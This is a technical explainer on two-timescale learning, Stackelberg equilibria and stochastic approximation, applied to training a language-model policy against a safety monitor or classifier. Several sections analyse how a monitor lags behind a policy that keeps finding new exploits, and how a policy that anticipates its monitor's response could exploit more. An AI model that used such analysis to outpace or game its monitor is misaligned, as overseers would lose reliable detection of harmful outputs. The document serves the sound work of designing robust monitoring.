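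The outcome when one side commits first can be far from the Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues take a textbook case of two firms that sell the same good at a price of 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the first firm 5 to make and the second firm 2. At the Nash equilibrium, the firms produce 30.7 and 33.7 units and earn about 940 and 1,133. If the first firm commits before the second, its best choice is 46 units. The second firm then produces only 26, and the profits become 1,058 and 676. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if the second firm's output stayed at 26, the first would earn more by producing 34.5. The first firm produces 46 only because the second would produce more if the first produced less.

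A leader never does worse than at a Nash equilibrium, as long as the follower's best response is always unique, because it could choose its Nash setting and get the Nash response. The follower may gain or lose. Here the second firm loses heavily, but in some games both sides prefer the same leader.

### When both sides prefer the monitor to follow

In Zrnic and colleagues' model, a decision-maker trains a classifier or predictor, and strategic agents change their features to get a better score from it. The agents adapt at a fixed pace, and the decision-maker chooses whether to update more slowly or more quickly than they do. Play converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads if it updates more slowly, and to the one in which the agents lead if it updates more quickly.

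The proofs assume a very large speed gap and agents who learn well enough to do about as well, on average, as they would with the best single choice in hindsight. They also assume a specific search method for the slow side. A slow decision-maker deploys a slightly altered model, waits for the agents to respond, measures its loss and then moves in the direction the result suggests. This method needs no knowledge of the agents' objective, but it converges slowly. If the decision-maker's loss is convex once it includes the agents' response, the average excess loss shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which makes the method unattractive for a large network.

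In linear regression, both sides can gain when the agents lead. Suppose the agents can all shift their features in the same direction, by a distance of up to 2, without changing the true outcome the decision-maker is predicting. They want the highest predicted outcome. If the true coefficients have length 1, Zrnic and colleagues' formulas give the following values.

| Who leads | Shift in features | Length of fitted coefficients | Excess prediction loss | Agents' gain in predicted outcome |
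|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A decision-maker that leads must allow for the largest possible shift, so its best predictor gives the features very little weight. The agents then shift as far as they can, because nothing they do will change the predictor soon. When the agents lead, a larger shift would make the retrained predictor discount the features more, so they stop halfway. Both sides are better off than when the decision-maker leads, and there is less manipulation. If the agents can shift by no more than 1, the order of play makes no difference.

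For logistic regression, a standard two-class classifier, neither side is worse off when the agents lead, whatever the distribution of the data. The result assumes that agents whose true label is negative all shift their features by the same amount, up to a fixed limit, to raise their scores, while positive cases do not move. It also assumes that true labels do not change and that each side has a unique best response.

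The agents do at least as well by leading because they could always choose the shift they would have made in response to the decision-maker's leading classifier. That classifier is also the best response to this shift, so the agents would get the same score as when they follow, and they may find a better shift. For the decision-maker, the argument depends on a special feature of the model. Raising the scores of negative cases is exactly what increases the classifier's loss, so the agents' best response is also the classifier's worst case. A leading classifier has to prepare for the worst case, whereas a following one only has to deal with the shift the agents chose. In simulations with a shift limit of 2, both sides did strictly better with the agents leading when 10% or 50% of cases were positive. At 90% positive, or with a limit of 1, the two equilibria were the same.

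This probably does not carry over to a monitor and a trained policy. A policy usually has a task to do as well as a monitor to satisfy, so its best response to the monitor need not be the monitor's worst case, in which case the decision-maker's half of the argument fails. The model also fixes the labels, so no agent can turn a negative case into a positive one, whereas developers train a policy against a monitor so that its outputs actually become acceptable. The classifier's loss is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a monitor with a low average loss may still miss a few very harmful outputs.

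The policy would also have to act as a leader, choosing its behavior in anticipation of the monitor's response. The agents in Zrnic and colleagues' model do this when they choose their features, but ordinary reinforcement learning only raises the policy's score under the current monitor. Their model may fit human attackers better than a policy in training, since people can notice that a filter changes every few hours and plan for it. But human attackers might not keep a fixed pace. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides can choose their speeds and both prefer to lead, each has a reason to slow down, perhaps until neither updates at all.

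### What the leader's gradient leaves out

An ordinary gradient update holds the other side still. To act as a leader, a learner also needs to know how the follower will respond. At the follower's best response its own gradient is zero, so ∂g/∂y = 0 at y = r(x) for every x. Differentiating this condition with respect to x gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x\,\partial y}+\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial y^2}\,r'(x)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r'(x)=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x\,\partial y}.$$

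The leader's *total gradient* is then the direct effect of changing x plus the effect that passes through the follower's response:

$$\frac{df}{dx}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,r'(x).$$

(With many parameters, the second derivatives become matrices, but the formula has the same form.)

In a zero-sum game, g = −f. At the follower's best response, ∂g/∂y is zero, so ∂f/∂y is also zero and the second term of the total gradient vanishes. A slow leader that uses only its ordinary gradient therefore follows the total gradient, provided the follower keeps up. In other games the second term usually remains, however fast the follower learns.

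In the two-firm example, suppose the second firm adjusts instantly while the first slowly follows its ordinary gradient. At the Nash equilibrium, producing slightly more has no direct effect on the first firm's profit. But each extra unit would make the second firm cut its output by half a unit, which is worth about 15.3 to the first firm. The ordinary gradient leaves out that gain, so the first firm stays at 30.7 units however fast its rival responds. If it follows the total gradient instead, it moves to 46 units.

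Whether a monitor and a policy form a zero-sum game depends on how developers train the monitor. In one setup, a discriminator learns to detect the policy's outputs, and the policy's reward is a task reward minus the discriminator's objective. The task reward doesn't depend on the discriminator's settings, so ∂f/∂y is still zero at the discriminator's optimum and the second term vanishes. By contrast, a reward model or safety classifier trained on human labels minimises its disagreement with those labels, while the policy's reward depends on the score it gives. The settings that minimise the disagreement generally won't maximise or minimise the policy's reward.

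A small example shows what the missing term can do. Let x be the policy's use of an exploit and y the penalty on it. Suppose the policy's reward is 0.6x − xy − x²/2, and the monitor's best response is to set y equal to x. With a very fast monitor and an ordinary gradient, the policy settles at x = 0.3. With the total gradient it settles at 0.2, and its reward rises from 0.045 to 0.06, because the calculation now includes the higher penalty that more exploitation brings. If the monitor instead became more lenient as a behaviour became more common, the second term would change sign and favour more exploitation. A policy that takes its monitor's response into account could therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on how the monitor responds. (Gauthier and colleagues apply the same gradient to reward models.)

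### A rule that includes the response

Fiez and colleagues propose that the leader use its total gradient while the follower uses its ordinary one. The leader's learning rate shrinks faster than the follower's, so their ratio tends to zero and the follower stays close to its best response. In a noisy simulation of the two firms, with learning rates of 1/k for the leader and 1/k^(2/3) for the follower at step k, production converged to 46 and 26 units. When both firms used ordinary gradients, production converged to the Nash values.

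In zero-sum games, every stable fixed point of this rule is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium (*strict* means that the curvature, as well as the slope, meets the required condition). In other games, the rule can converge to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts nearby, but it can also settle at a point that isn't one, or cycle. Fiez and colleagues' convergence proofs assume that the follower has a stable best response that varies smoothly with the leader's setting. A monitor that suddenly switches from one way of detecting an exploit to another would break that assumption.

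The rule can be useful even in a zero-sum game, where the second term vanishes at the follower's optimum. In practice the follower is never exactly at its optimum, and the term corrects for its tracking error. Near an equilibrium, this correction cancels the follower's influence on the leader's update, so the corresponding block of the Jacobian is zero. The eigenvalues are then those of each side separately, and they are real, so the two sides no longer cycle. Fiez and colleagues tested this on a simple GAN learning a covariance matrix of up to 25 by 25. The ordinary simultaneous updates cycled, and the Stackelberg rule converged in fewer iterations.

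The inverse matrix in r′(x) has as many rows as the follower has parameters, so nobody could compute it in full for a large monitor. An alternative is to solve a linear equation approximately, but this has to be done at every update. LOLA, a rule developed for agents that learn alongside each other, takes less computation because it replaces the inverse with the follower's learning rate. According to Fiez and colleagues, LOLA may converge to points that are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria.

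A developer also has to decide which side should use the total gradient. Using it for the policy trains the policy to account for, and possibly influence, how its monitor will change. For safety, it seems more natural to make the monitor the slow leader and update it based on how the policy will respond. That requires estimating how a small change in the monitor would alter the policy after further training, which takes a lot of compute for a language model.

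### How large the ratio must be

Even in a zero-sum game, where an ordinary gradient is enough in principle, the follower has to learn fast enough. Earlier theory covered the limit of an infinitely fast follower, which no one can run. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* proves two theorems about finite ratios of the follower's learning rate to the leader's. Both concern continuous-time training in a zero-sum game where the policy leads and the monitor follows.

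The first theorem covers regular fixed points, where neither the monitor's own curvature nor the leader's total curvature is zero in any direction. Such a point is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold τ\* if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. The second theorem covers fixed points that are stable at τ = 1 but are not strict local Stackelberg equilibria. Each of these is unstable at every ratio above some finite τ₀.

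As τ grows, the eigenvalues separate into two groups. One group approaches fixed values that depend on the curvature of the leader's cost along the monitor's response. The other grows in proportion to τ and depends on the curvature of the monitor's own cost. For large τ, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when both curvatures have the signs that a strict Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

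The paper's quadratic example makes the threshold concrete. It has two parameters on each side, but it splits into two independent games, one of which is stable at every ratio. At a convenient scale, the other is

$$f(x,y)=-x^2-2xy-\tfrac12y^2,$$

which the policy minimises over x and the monitor maximises over y. The monitor's best response is y = −2x. Substituting it gives f = x², which is smallest at x = 0, so (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since with y fixed at 0 the policy could lower f = −x² by moving in either direction. The training equations and eigenvalues are

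$$\dot x=2x+2y,\quad \dot y=-\tau(2x+y),\qquad \lambda=\frac{2-\tau\pm\sqrt{\tau^2-12\tau+4}}{2}.$$

At τ = 1, the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.32i, so the pair spirals outwards. At τ = 2, they are ±2i and the pair cycles. Above 2 it settles, so τ\* is exactly 2.

The number 2 has a simple meaning here. Left to itself, the policy moves away from the fixed point at a rate of 2, while the monitor returns to its best response at a rate of τ. More generally, let p be the rate at which the policy moves away by itself, d the monitor's damping and c the strength of the interaction. A pair with one parameter on each side then settles if

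$$\tau>\frac{p}{d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c^2>pd.$$

The second condition requires the monitor's response to be strong enough to reverse the policy's own drift. This doesn't depend on the speed ratio, so if the condition fails, a faster monitor cannot help. The damped Dirac-GAN settled at any ratio because p was zero. A positive p seems plausible for language models, because a policy that uses an exploit more often also gets more chances to learn from it, but there is no estimate of how large p is.

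Reversing every sign in f gives an example of the second theorem. The monitor's response at (0, 0) is now the worst possible, because with x = 0 the quantity it should maximise is y²/2. The pair still settles there at τ = 1, where the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 1.32i. A developer would see flat training curves and might conclude that training had succeeded. The point becomes unstable above τ = 2. The paper embeds this fixed point in a larger game with two proper equilibria and runs training from the same start at several ratios. Training converged to the bad fixed point at a ratio of 0.75, cycled nearby at 2, and reached one of the proper equilibria at 5 and 12.

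Changing the ratio can also change which of several good equilibria training reaches. In another of the paper's simulations, a pair that started at (−10, −2) reached a distant Nash equilibrium at τ = 1, but at higher ratios it reached a much nearer Stackelberg equilibrium at about (−11, −11). Two stable runs with different ratios may therefore produce policies that behave quite differently.

These theorems are local, so they do not rule out a cycle farther from the fixed point. They also do not directly apply to a safety classifier trained on labels, since that game is not zero-sum. Calculating τ\* is impractical for large models because it requires the second derivatives at the fixed point and the eigenvalues of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two parameter counts. For a policy and a monitor with a million parameters each, the matrix would have a trillion rows. In practice,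 developers have to try several ratios.

### What a very fast monitor costs

Choosing a ratio far above any plausible threshold, as the theorems might suggest, can make training much slower when the policy and monitor learn in finite steps. As shown earlier, an eigenvalue −a ± ib limits the policy's step size h to 2a/(a² + b²), and the smallest such limit over all the eigenvalues applies. The next table uses the quadratic game above, and its last column gives the fraction of a disturbance that disappears in each step if h is half the limit.

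| Speed ratio τ | Eigenvalues | Largest stable step h | Disturbance removed per step at half that h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 ± 2.40i | 0.167 | 2% |
| 5 | −1.5 ± 2.78i | 0.300 | 12% |
| 10 | −4 ± 2i | 0.400 | 55% |
| 20 | −2.60 and −15.4 | 0.130 | 17% |
| 100 | −2.09 and −95.9 | 0.021 | 2% |

The pair learns about as slowly at a ratio of 100 as at a ratio of 3, which is barely above the threshold. At 3, the pair circles so strongly that only small steps are safe. At 100, it doesn't circle, but the monitor overshoots its best response unless its learning rate, τh, is below about 2. That limits the policy's rate to about 0.02, so the policy hardly moves. In general, the monitor's rate must stay below roughly 2 divided by its largest curvature. Once it reaches that limit, the only way to raise τ is to slow the policy down.

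Taking many monitor steps between policy updates avoids part of this problem, because each step can use a safe learning rate and the monitor still gets close to its best response. The extra steps require more computation. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* points out that a higher learning rate may achieve a similar effect with fewer gradient calculations, and that many developers fix the number of discriminator steps without investigating the ratio of learning rates.

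How many steps are enough? Zrnic and colleagues give a sufficient number for a follower that uses gradient descent. It depends on κ, the ratio of the follower's largest curvature to its smallest (or to a related constant if its loss is not convex). With a learning rate close to one over the largest curvature, the condition works out to

$$\text{steps per leader update}>\frac{\ln\kappa}{-\ln(1-1/\kappa)}.$$

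For κ = 10 this is 22 steps, and for κ = 100 it is 459. With more steps than this, the leader's performance bound has the same order as with a follower that responds instantly, even though the number of steps never grows. These step counts are conservative, and real monitors may need far fewer.

The result depends on the follower starting each round from where it finished the last one. If it restarted from an arbitrary setting every time, the total error would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. By analogy, a developer who wants a monitor to keep up with a policy should normally continue training the monitor's existing weights. Retraining from scratch may make sense if the old weights have become stuck, but the monitor then needs enough steps to converge again before the policy changes.

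### Speed and regularisation in image generators

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* tests the choice of ratio mainly on GANs trained on two image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and CelebA (faces). The generator's learning rate started at 0.0001 in every run, and the discriminator's was 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as high. Both rates decayed together. The discriminator had the R₁ gradient penalty of Mescheder and colleagues, with a weight of 1 or 10. The scores below are Fréchet Inception Distances, which measure how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. They are means over three runs after 150,000 updates, using a moving average of the generator's weights.

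| Speed ratio τ | CIFAR-10, penalty 10 | CIFAR-10, penalty 1 | CelebA, penalty 10 | CelebA, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.29 | 24.60 | 7.07 | 7.01 |
| 2 | 22.36 | 21.05 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| 4 | 21.62 | 19.49 | 5.93 | 5.59 |
| 8 | 22.52 | 20.27 | 6.43 | 5.70 |

A ratio of 4 was best in all four columns, but raising the ratio from 1 to 2 gave 69% to 89% of the improvement. Scores near the optimum were also fairly close. For example, after 300,000 updates with the lighter penalty, the CelebA scores at ratios of 2 and 4 were 5.00 and 4.95. Equal learning rates were clearly the worst choice throughout, though people often use them by default.

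The lighter penalty did better at every ratio. This broadly fits the Dirac-GAN, where a lightly damped pair settles faster than a heavily damped one if its monitor learns quickly enough.

The results match that account only in part. In the Dirac-GAN, a penalty ten times as strong lowers the best ratio a hundredfold, whereas here the best ratio was 4 with either penalty. As expected, though, raising the ratio too far did more harm with the heavy penalty. On CelebA, going from 4 to 8 worsened the score by 0.50 with the heavy penalty and by 0.11 with the light one. On CIFAR-10, the gap between penalties was much smaller, with the score worsening by 0.90 with the heavy penalty and 0.78 with the light one.

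On CIFAR-10, averaging the generator's weights over a longer period helped most when the ratio was lowest. With the light penalty and 300,000 updates, it improved the score by 3.7 at a ratio of 1 and 2.6 at a ratio of 8. Averaging smooths out circling, some of which a faster discriminator may already have removed. On CelebA, with the heavy penalty and 150,000 updates, averaging helped more at the higher ratio, improving the score by 0.35 at a ratio of 1 and 0.58 at a ratio of 8. A developer who cannot change the ratio may be able to recover part of the benefit by averaging, although it did not recover all of it in these runs.

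Developers have little reason to copy the ratio of 4 for a language model and its safety classifier. The runs used RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient, so the ratio of learning rates was not the exact ratio of speeds. The generator's initial rate also never changed, so every increase in the ratio raised the discriminator's rate, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of that rate. A developer who repeats the sweep could run it twice, once with the policy's rate fixed and once with the monitor's, and see whether the same ratio works best both times.

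## Setting learning rates when updates are noisy

The stability calculations so far assumed that each side follows its exact gradient. In practice, a monitor learns from a batch of labelled outputs and a policy from a batch of sampled replies, so every update contains random error. *Stochastic approximation* is the theory of methods that take repeated small steps along noisy estimates of a direction. Any one step may be badly wrong, but if the errors average to zero and the steps shrink at a suitable pace, the errors largely cancel while the movement in the true direction adds up.

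### The two-timescale theorem

Let φ be the monitor's setting and θ the policy's. At step k they update by

$$\phi_{k+1}=\phi_k+\alpha_k\,[h(\phi_k,\theta_k)+\text{noise}],\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\beta_k\,[g(\phi_k,\theta_k)+\text{noise}],$$

where h and g are the average updates. The monitor is the fast side here, so its step size α is larger than the policy's β and the speed ratio τ is α/β. (The same theorem holds with the roles exchanged.) Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the first convergence proof to Vivek Borkar in 1997. In its usual form, the theorem has these conditions:

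- Both step sizes have infinite sums: Σα_k = Σβ_k = ∞.
- Their squares have finite sums: Σ(α_k² + β_k²) < ∞.
- The ratio of the slow step to the fast step, β_k/α_k, tends to zero.
- If the policy stays at any θ, the monitor's average update leads it from every start to a single best response φ\*(θ). A policy step of length s moves φ\* by at most Ks, for some constant K.
- If the monitor always sits at its best response, the policy's average update leads it from every start to a single setting θ\*.
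- The average updates vary smoothly, and the noise has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, with limited variance.
- The settings φ_k and θ_k stay bounded.

Then, with probability one,

$$\phi_k-\phi^*(\theta_k)\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_k\to\theta^*.$$

The tracking error vanishes and the policy settles.

### What each condition does

The step sizes must shrink, but not too quickly. If their sum were finite, the monitor or the policy could stop short of its target. For example, let the policy's average update be θ\* − θ, where θ is its current parameter, and let its step sizes be 1/k² from k = 2 onwards. Each step then multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 1/k² in the absence of noise. The product of these factors is ½, so the policy covers only half the distance to θ\*.

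The condition on squares controls the noise. A step of size α_k adds random error with a variance proportional to α_k². If the squares have a finite sum, the total variance of the noise added after step k tends to zero as k grows, so late noise can't push the pair far from its average path. That path follows the continuous equations of the eigenvalue test, so the proof can use those equations.

Under the ratio condition, the policy barely changes while the monitor adapts. A monitor with damping d takes roughly 1/(dα_k) steps to close most of the gap to its best response. Over those steps, the policy's step sizes add up to only β_k/(dα_k), which tends to zero. The monitor is therefore nearly always at its best response to the current policy, so the policy's average update is close to g(φ\*(θ), θ). This depends on θ alone, so the monitor and the policy can be analyzed separately.

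Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, call the slow side "quasi-static" and compare the method with a nested loop, in which the fast side trains almost to convergence before each slow update. The nested loop works but needs more and more time between slow updates. They also explain why the ratio of slow to fast step sizes should tend to zero, although a small fixed ratio might be enough. How small a fixed ratio must be depends on unknown functions, whereas if the ratio tends to zero, the fast side's relative speed eventually exceeds any finite threshold τ\*.

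If the monitor had several best responses to the same policy, φ\*(θ) would not be a function, and the policy's simplified equation would be ill-defined. If the best response could jump, even a tiny policy step might reopen a large gap between the monitor and its best response.

Boundedness matters because the pair may spiral outwards before the ratio gets large enough. The guarantees of smoothness and limited noise are useful only over a region of limited size. Many papers assume that the parameters stay within such a region. A developer can enforce this by clipping them to a fixed range after each update, which the literature calls *projection*.

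### A schedule that meets the conditions

Suitable step sizes at update k are k^(−2/3) for the monitor and 1/k for the policy. Both sequences have infinite sums, but their squares, k^(−4/3) and k^(−2), have finite sums. The ratio of the policy's step size to the monitor's is k^(−1/3). At update 1,000, the monitor's step size is 0.01 and the policy's is 0.001, so the ratio is 0.1 and τ is 10. At update 1,000,000, they are 0.0001 and 0.000001, so the ratio is 0.01 and τ is 100.

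With a damping of 1, the monitor needs about 100 steps to close most of a gap at step 1,000, and the policy's step sizes over that period add up to 0.1. At step 1,000,000, the monitor needs about 10,000 steps, but the policy's step sizes over that period add up to only 0.01.

This schedule is slow. The policy's steps sum to about 7.5 over the first 1,000 updates and only 6.9 over the next 999,000. If the threshold τ\* were 20, the pair would not pass it until step 8,000.

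The constant in front of 1/k also affects how quickly the policy recovers from disturbances. If the policy's steps are β₀/k and its average update pulls it back with strength μ, a disturbance shrinks roughly as k^(−μβ₀). With μβ₀ = 0.1, about a quarter of it remains after a million steps. Doan (2020) requires μβ₀ to be at least 2 for the convergence rate he proves in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Convergence and Finite-Time Performance*. A developer who starts with a very low policy rate and then decays it as 1/k may therefore see a flat curve because the policy has almost stopped moving, even if it is still far from its solution.

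### How fast the policy's error shrinks

The theorem guarantees convergence but doesn't give a rate. For linear updates, Konda and Tsitsiklis show that each side's variance ends up proportional to its own step size. With policy steps of 1/k, the policy's mean-square error therefore falls as 1/k, and its leading term doesn't depend on the monitor's schedule as long as the ratio of policy step to monitor step tends to zero. The monitor's schedule does affect early training, because large monitor steps can cause big oscillations and a large ratio prolongs this phase.

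The monitor's exponent cannot be arbitrarily small. *Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) reports simulations with correlated noise in which the slow side did not converge as predicted once the fast step sizes decayed more slowly than k^(−0.5).

Nonlinear updates are harder because the monitor's errors don't affect the policy in proportion to their size. In Doan's analysis, two terms limit the rate, one of order α_kβ_k from the monitor's noise and one of order β_k³/α_k² from the movement of its target. Raising α_k increases the first term and reduces the second. They balance when α_k = β_k^(2/3), and the policy's mean-square error then falls as k^(−2/3).

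Later work improved on this. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) reaches a rate of 1/k with a modified algorithm that also maintains running estimates of the two average updates. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, kept the ordinary updates and proved a rate of k^(−a) for monitor steps of k^(−a), where a can be arbitrarily close to 1. But τ grows more slowly as a approaches 1. With a = 0.9 and equal initial learning rates, τ is only about 4 after a million steps.

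Whether ordinary updates could do better was open until Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, found that the answer depends on how smoothly the policy's update responds to the tracking error. They split that response into a linear part, which averages out, and a remainder of order |e|^(1+ρ), where e is the tracking error and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The policy's mean-square error is then at most of order

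$$k^{-1}+k^{-a(1+\rho)},$$

and they give an example in which ordinary updates do no better.

The remainder is a problem because it needn't average to zero. Suppose the policy reacts more strongly to an over-strict monitor than to an equally over-lenient one. Then even if the monitor errs equally often in both directions, its errors push the policy steadily one way. At step 1,000 of the schedule above, the monitor's typical error is around √0.01 = 0.1. This produces a push of order 0.1 if the policy's response has a kink at the best response (ρ = 0), but only about 0.01 if the response is smoothly curved (ρ = 1). The policy's own noise is around 0.03, so only the push from the kink exceeds it. Kinks are common in monitoring because penalties often apply only above a threshold and developers often clip rewards.

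| Updates | Policy's mean-square error | Increase in steps for a tenfold smaller typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Konda and Tsitsiklis) | 1/k | 100 times |
| Nonlinear (Doan) | k^(−2/3) | 1,000 times |
| Nonlinear, a = 0.9 (Chandak) | k^(−0.9) | about 170 times |
| Nonlinear with a smooth remainder, ρ = 1 (Sarkar and Aggarwal) | 1/k | 100 times |

Sarkar and Aggarwal can also remove the push by subtracting a running average of the nonlinear term from the policy's update. The average learns more slowly than the monitor and faster than the policy. This restores the 1/k rate for every ρ. In their simplified model, the algorithm can observe the nonlinear term directly. With a real monitor, isolating the term would require knowing the best response, which the developer doesn't know.

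### Data that the policy generates

Most of these rates assume that the noise at each step is independent of the past. An agent working through a long task violates this assumption because each state depends on the one before. The standard model for such data is a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, and the resulting errors are called *Markovian noise*. For a language model that answers unrelated prompts, the correlation between successive outputs is probably minor, and the larger complication is that the policy determines which outputs appear.

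Mahadevan and colleagues deal with the correlation and prove boundedness instead of assuming it. Their argument supposes that the settings grow without limit and divides them by the largest size reached so far. At very large scales the updates approach a simpler limiting form, in which the monitor moves towards a best response whose size is proportional to the policy's. The monitor therefore can't become much larger than the policy has ever been:

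$$\|\phi_n\|\le C\,\Bigl(1+\max_{i\le n}\|\theta_i\|\Bigr).$$

Earlier proofs compared the monitor and the policy at the same step, which is too strict when the data are correlated. Once the monitor's growth is controlled, the limiting equation for the policy pulls it back towards zero, so the policy cannot grow without limit, and convergence follows.

They also correct an error in an earlier proof, which took a bounded mean square to imply that the settings themselves stay bounded. For example, a quantity that equals √n with probability 1/n at step n, and is otherwise zero, has a mean square of exactly 1 at every step. Yet if the steps are independent, it keeps reaching new highs forever. A monitor could likewise have a small mean-square tracking error and still make rare, ever larger errors.

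Their theorem does not cover a policy that changes its own data. The Markov chain has one fixed long-run distribution, as when a learner studies records that another policy produced. Singh, Borkar and Moulines (2026), in *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, let the slow side control the chain, which is the case that matters when a monitor trains on the current policy's behaviour. They divide training into blocks. If e is the tracking error at the start of a block, then throughout the block it stays below

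$$W e+C\left(\delta+\alpha+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right),$$

where W starts at 1 and shrinks as the block proceeds, and α and β are the step sizes at its start. The term β/α is the lag behind a moving target, and δ is an allowance for bad luck. The probability that noise exceeds the allowance is at most 2DN·exp(−cδ²/α), for a monitor with D parameters and a block of N steps.

This bound holds at a finite time and for a whole stretch of training at once, whereas the classical theorem describes only the limit. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the exponent 100 times as large for the same δ. The constants C and c are impractical to calculate for a large network, so the bound is more useful for its scaling than for numerical estimates. With the schedule above, both the noise and the lag shrink roughly as n^(−1/3).

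Singh and colleagues still assume that the fast side stays bounded, or enforce this by projection. They also require that the chain's transition probabilities change smoothly with the policy, and that some reference state recurs within a limited average time under every policy. An agent that can take irreversible actions breaks the recurrence condition unless its environment resets between tasks. A language model that always chooses the most probable next word could break the smoothness condition, because a tiny change in its weights can change the whole reply.

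The main application of these results is actor–critic learning, in which a critic learns to estimate how well the actor's current behaviour will do. The critic is the closest thing in the theory to a monitor, but it predicts the reward and does not check whether the reward is right. For one such algorithm, the gap between the actor's performance and that of the best policy within the allowed range shrinks as (log n)/n.

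### A monitor that never stops learning

A monitor that has to catch new exploits can't let its steps shrink to zero. At step 1,000,000 of the schedule above, the monitor would need about 6,900 steps to close half of a new gap, compared with 69 at a constant step of 0.01. But constant steps violate the condition on squares, and the ratio of the two step sizes no longer tends to zero. The monitor and policy then approach a neighbourhood of the fixed point and keep moving around inside it.

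The size of the tracking error follows from the bound Ks/c in the first section. Here the fraction c of the gap that the monitor closes is αd, and the policy's step length s is βg, where g now stands for the size of the policy's average update. The lag is therefore

$$\frac{K\beta g}{\alpha d}=\frac{Kg}{d\,\tau},$$

so doubling the speed ratio halves it. Noise adds a second part. Each step multiplies the existing error by 1 − αd and adds fresh noise of variance α²σ². The variance V stops changing when V = (1 − αd)²V + α²σ², which gives V ≈ ασ²/(2d) for small α. Together,

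$$\text{mean-square tracking error}\approx\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{2d}+\left(\frac{Kg}{d\,\tau}\right)^2.$$

*The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (Lamouri, Baudry and Gast, 2026) proves a general bound of the same form, α + β²/α² up to constants. The proof allows the noise to depend on the settings of both sides, which would suit a monitor that chooses which outputs people label.

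In the next table, the policy's step is 0.001 and K, g, d and σ are all 1.

| Speed ratio τ | Monitor's step α | Lag | Typical noise | Typical tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A monitor that learns too fast fits the noise in its labels. This problem is separate from the overshoot in the previous section and starts at much lower learning rates. The error is smallest when α³ = 4K²g²β²/(dσ²), so the best monitor step grows as the policy's step to the power 2/3, as in Doan's balance. Slowing the policy a thousandfold therefore raises the best speed ratio tenfold. Using four times as many labels per update would cut the noise variance to a quarter, raise the best ratio by a factor of about 1.6 and reduce the typical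 error by about 37%.

The lag depends on g, so it shrinks as the policy settles and grows again when the policy finds something new to exploit. A ratio tuned while the policy was settled will then be too low. Decaying both learning rates together, as in the image-generator runs described earlier, reduces the noise but leaves the lag unchanged for a given g.

Noise in the monitor also limits how precisely the policy can settle. *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Dotson and colleagues, 2024) shows that with linear updates and constant steps, α for the monitor and β for the policy, the pair converges to a stable random distribution. Each side's variance scales with its own step, and its average offset from the fixed point scales with both steps, so the policy's mean-square error is of order β + α². Lamouri and colleagues prove that in nonlinear pairs this error can be of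 order α, however slowly the policy learns. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the error is about 0.0002 in the linear case and can be about 0.01 in the nonlinear case.

Slowing the policy further would barely help in the nonlinear case, so a developer would have to lower the monitor's step size or give it cleaner labels. Averaging late checkpoints removes much of the random movement but not the offset. In the linear case, Kwon and colleagues also cancel the largest part of the offset by combining results from different step sizes.

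### Large networks and adaptive optimisers

A large monitor most clearly fails the condition that there is a single best response. Doan assumes *strong monotonicity*, meaning that the monitor's average update always pulls any two of its settings together at some minimum rate. Lamouri and colleagues assume the same, and Singh and colleagues assume a similar contraction. But a neural network has many weight settings that fit the same labels equally well. Some of these agree on everything the policy has produced so far but disagree about what it might produce next. The theory doesn't address which of them the monitor reaches, though this can decide whether it catches the next exploit.

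A monitor meets the condition if developers freeze a network's features and train only a final linear layer, with the logistic loss and some weight decay, because its best response is then unique and moves smoothly with the data. In Lamouri and colleagues' analysis, K is at most the smoothness constant of the monitor's update divided by its minimum pull. If the smoothness constant is 1 and the only guaranteed pull comes from a weight decay of 0.01, K could be as high as 100, and the bound on the lag would be correspondingly loose. A linear layer may also be unable to represent the exploit.

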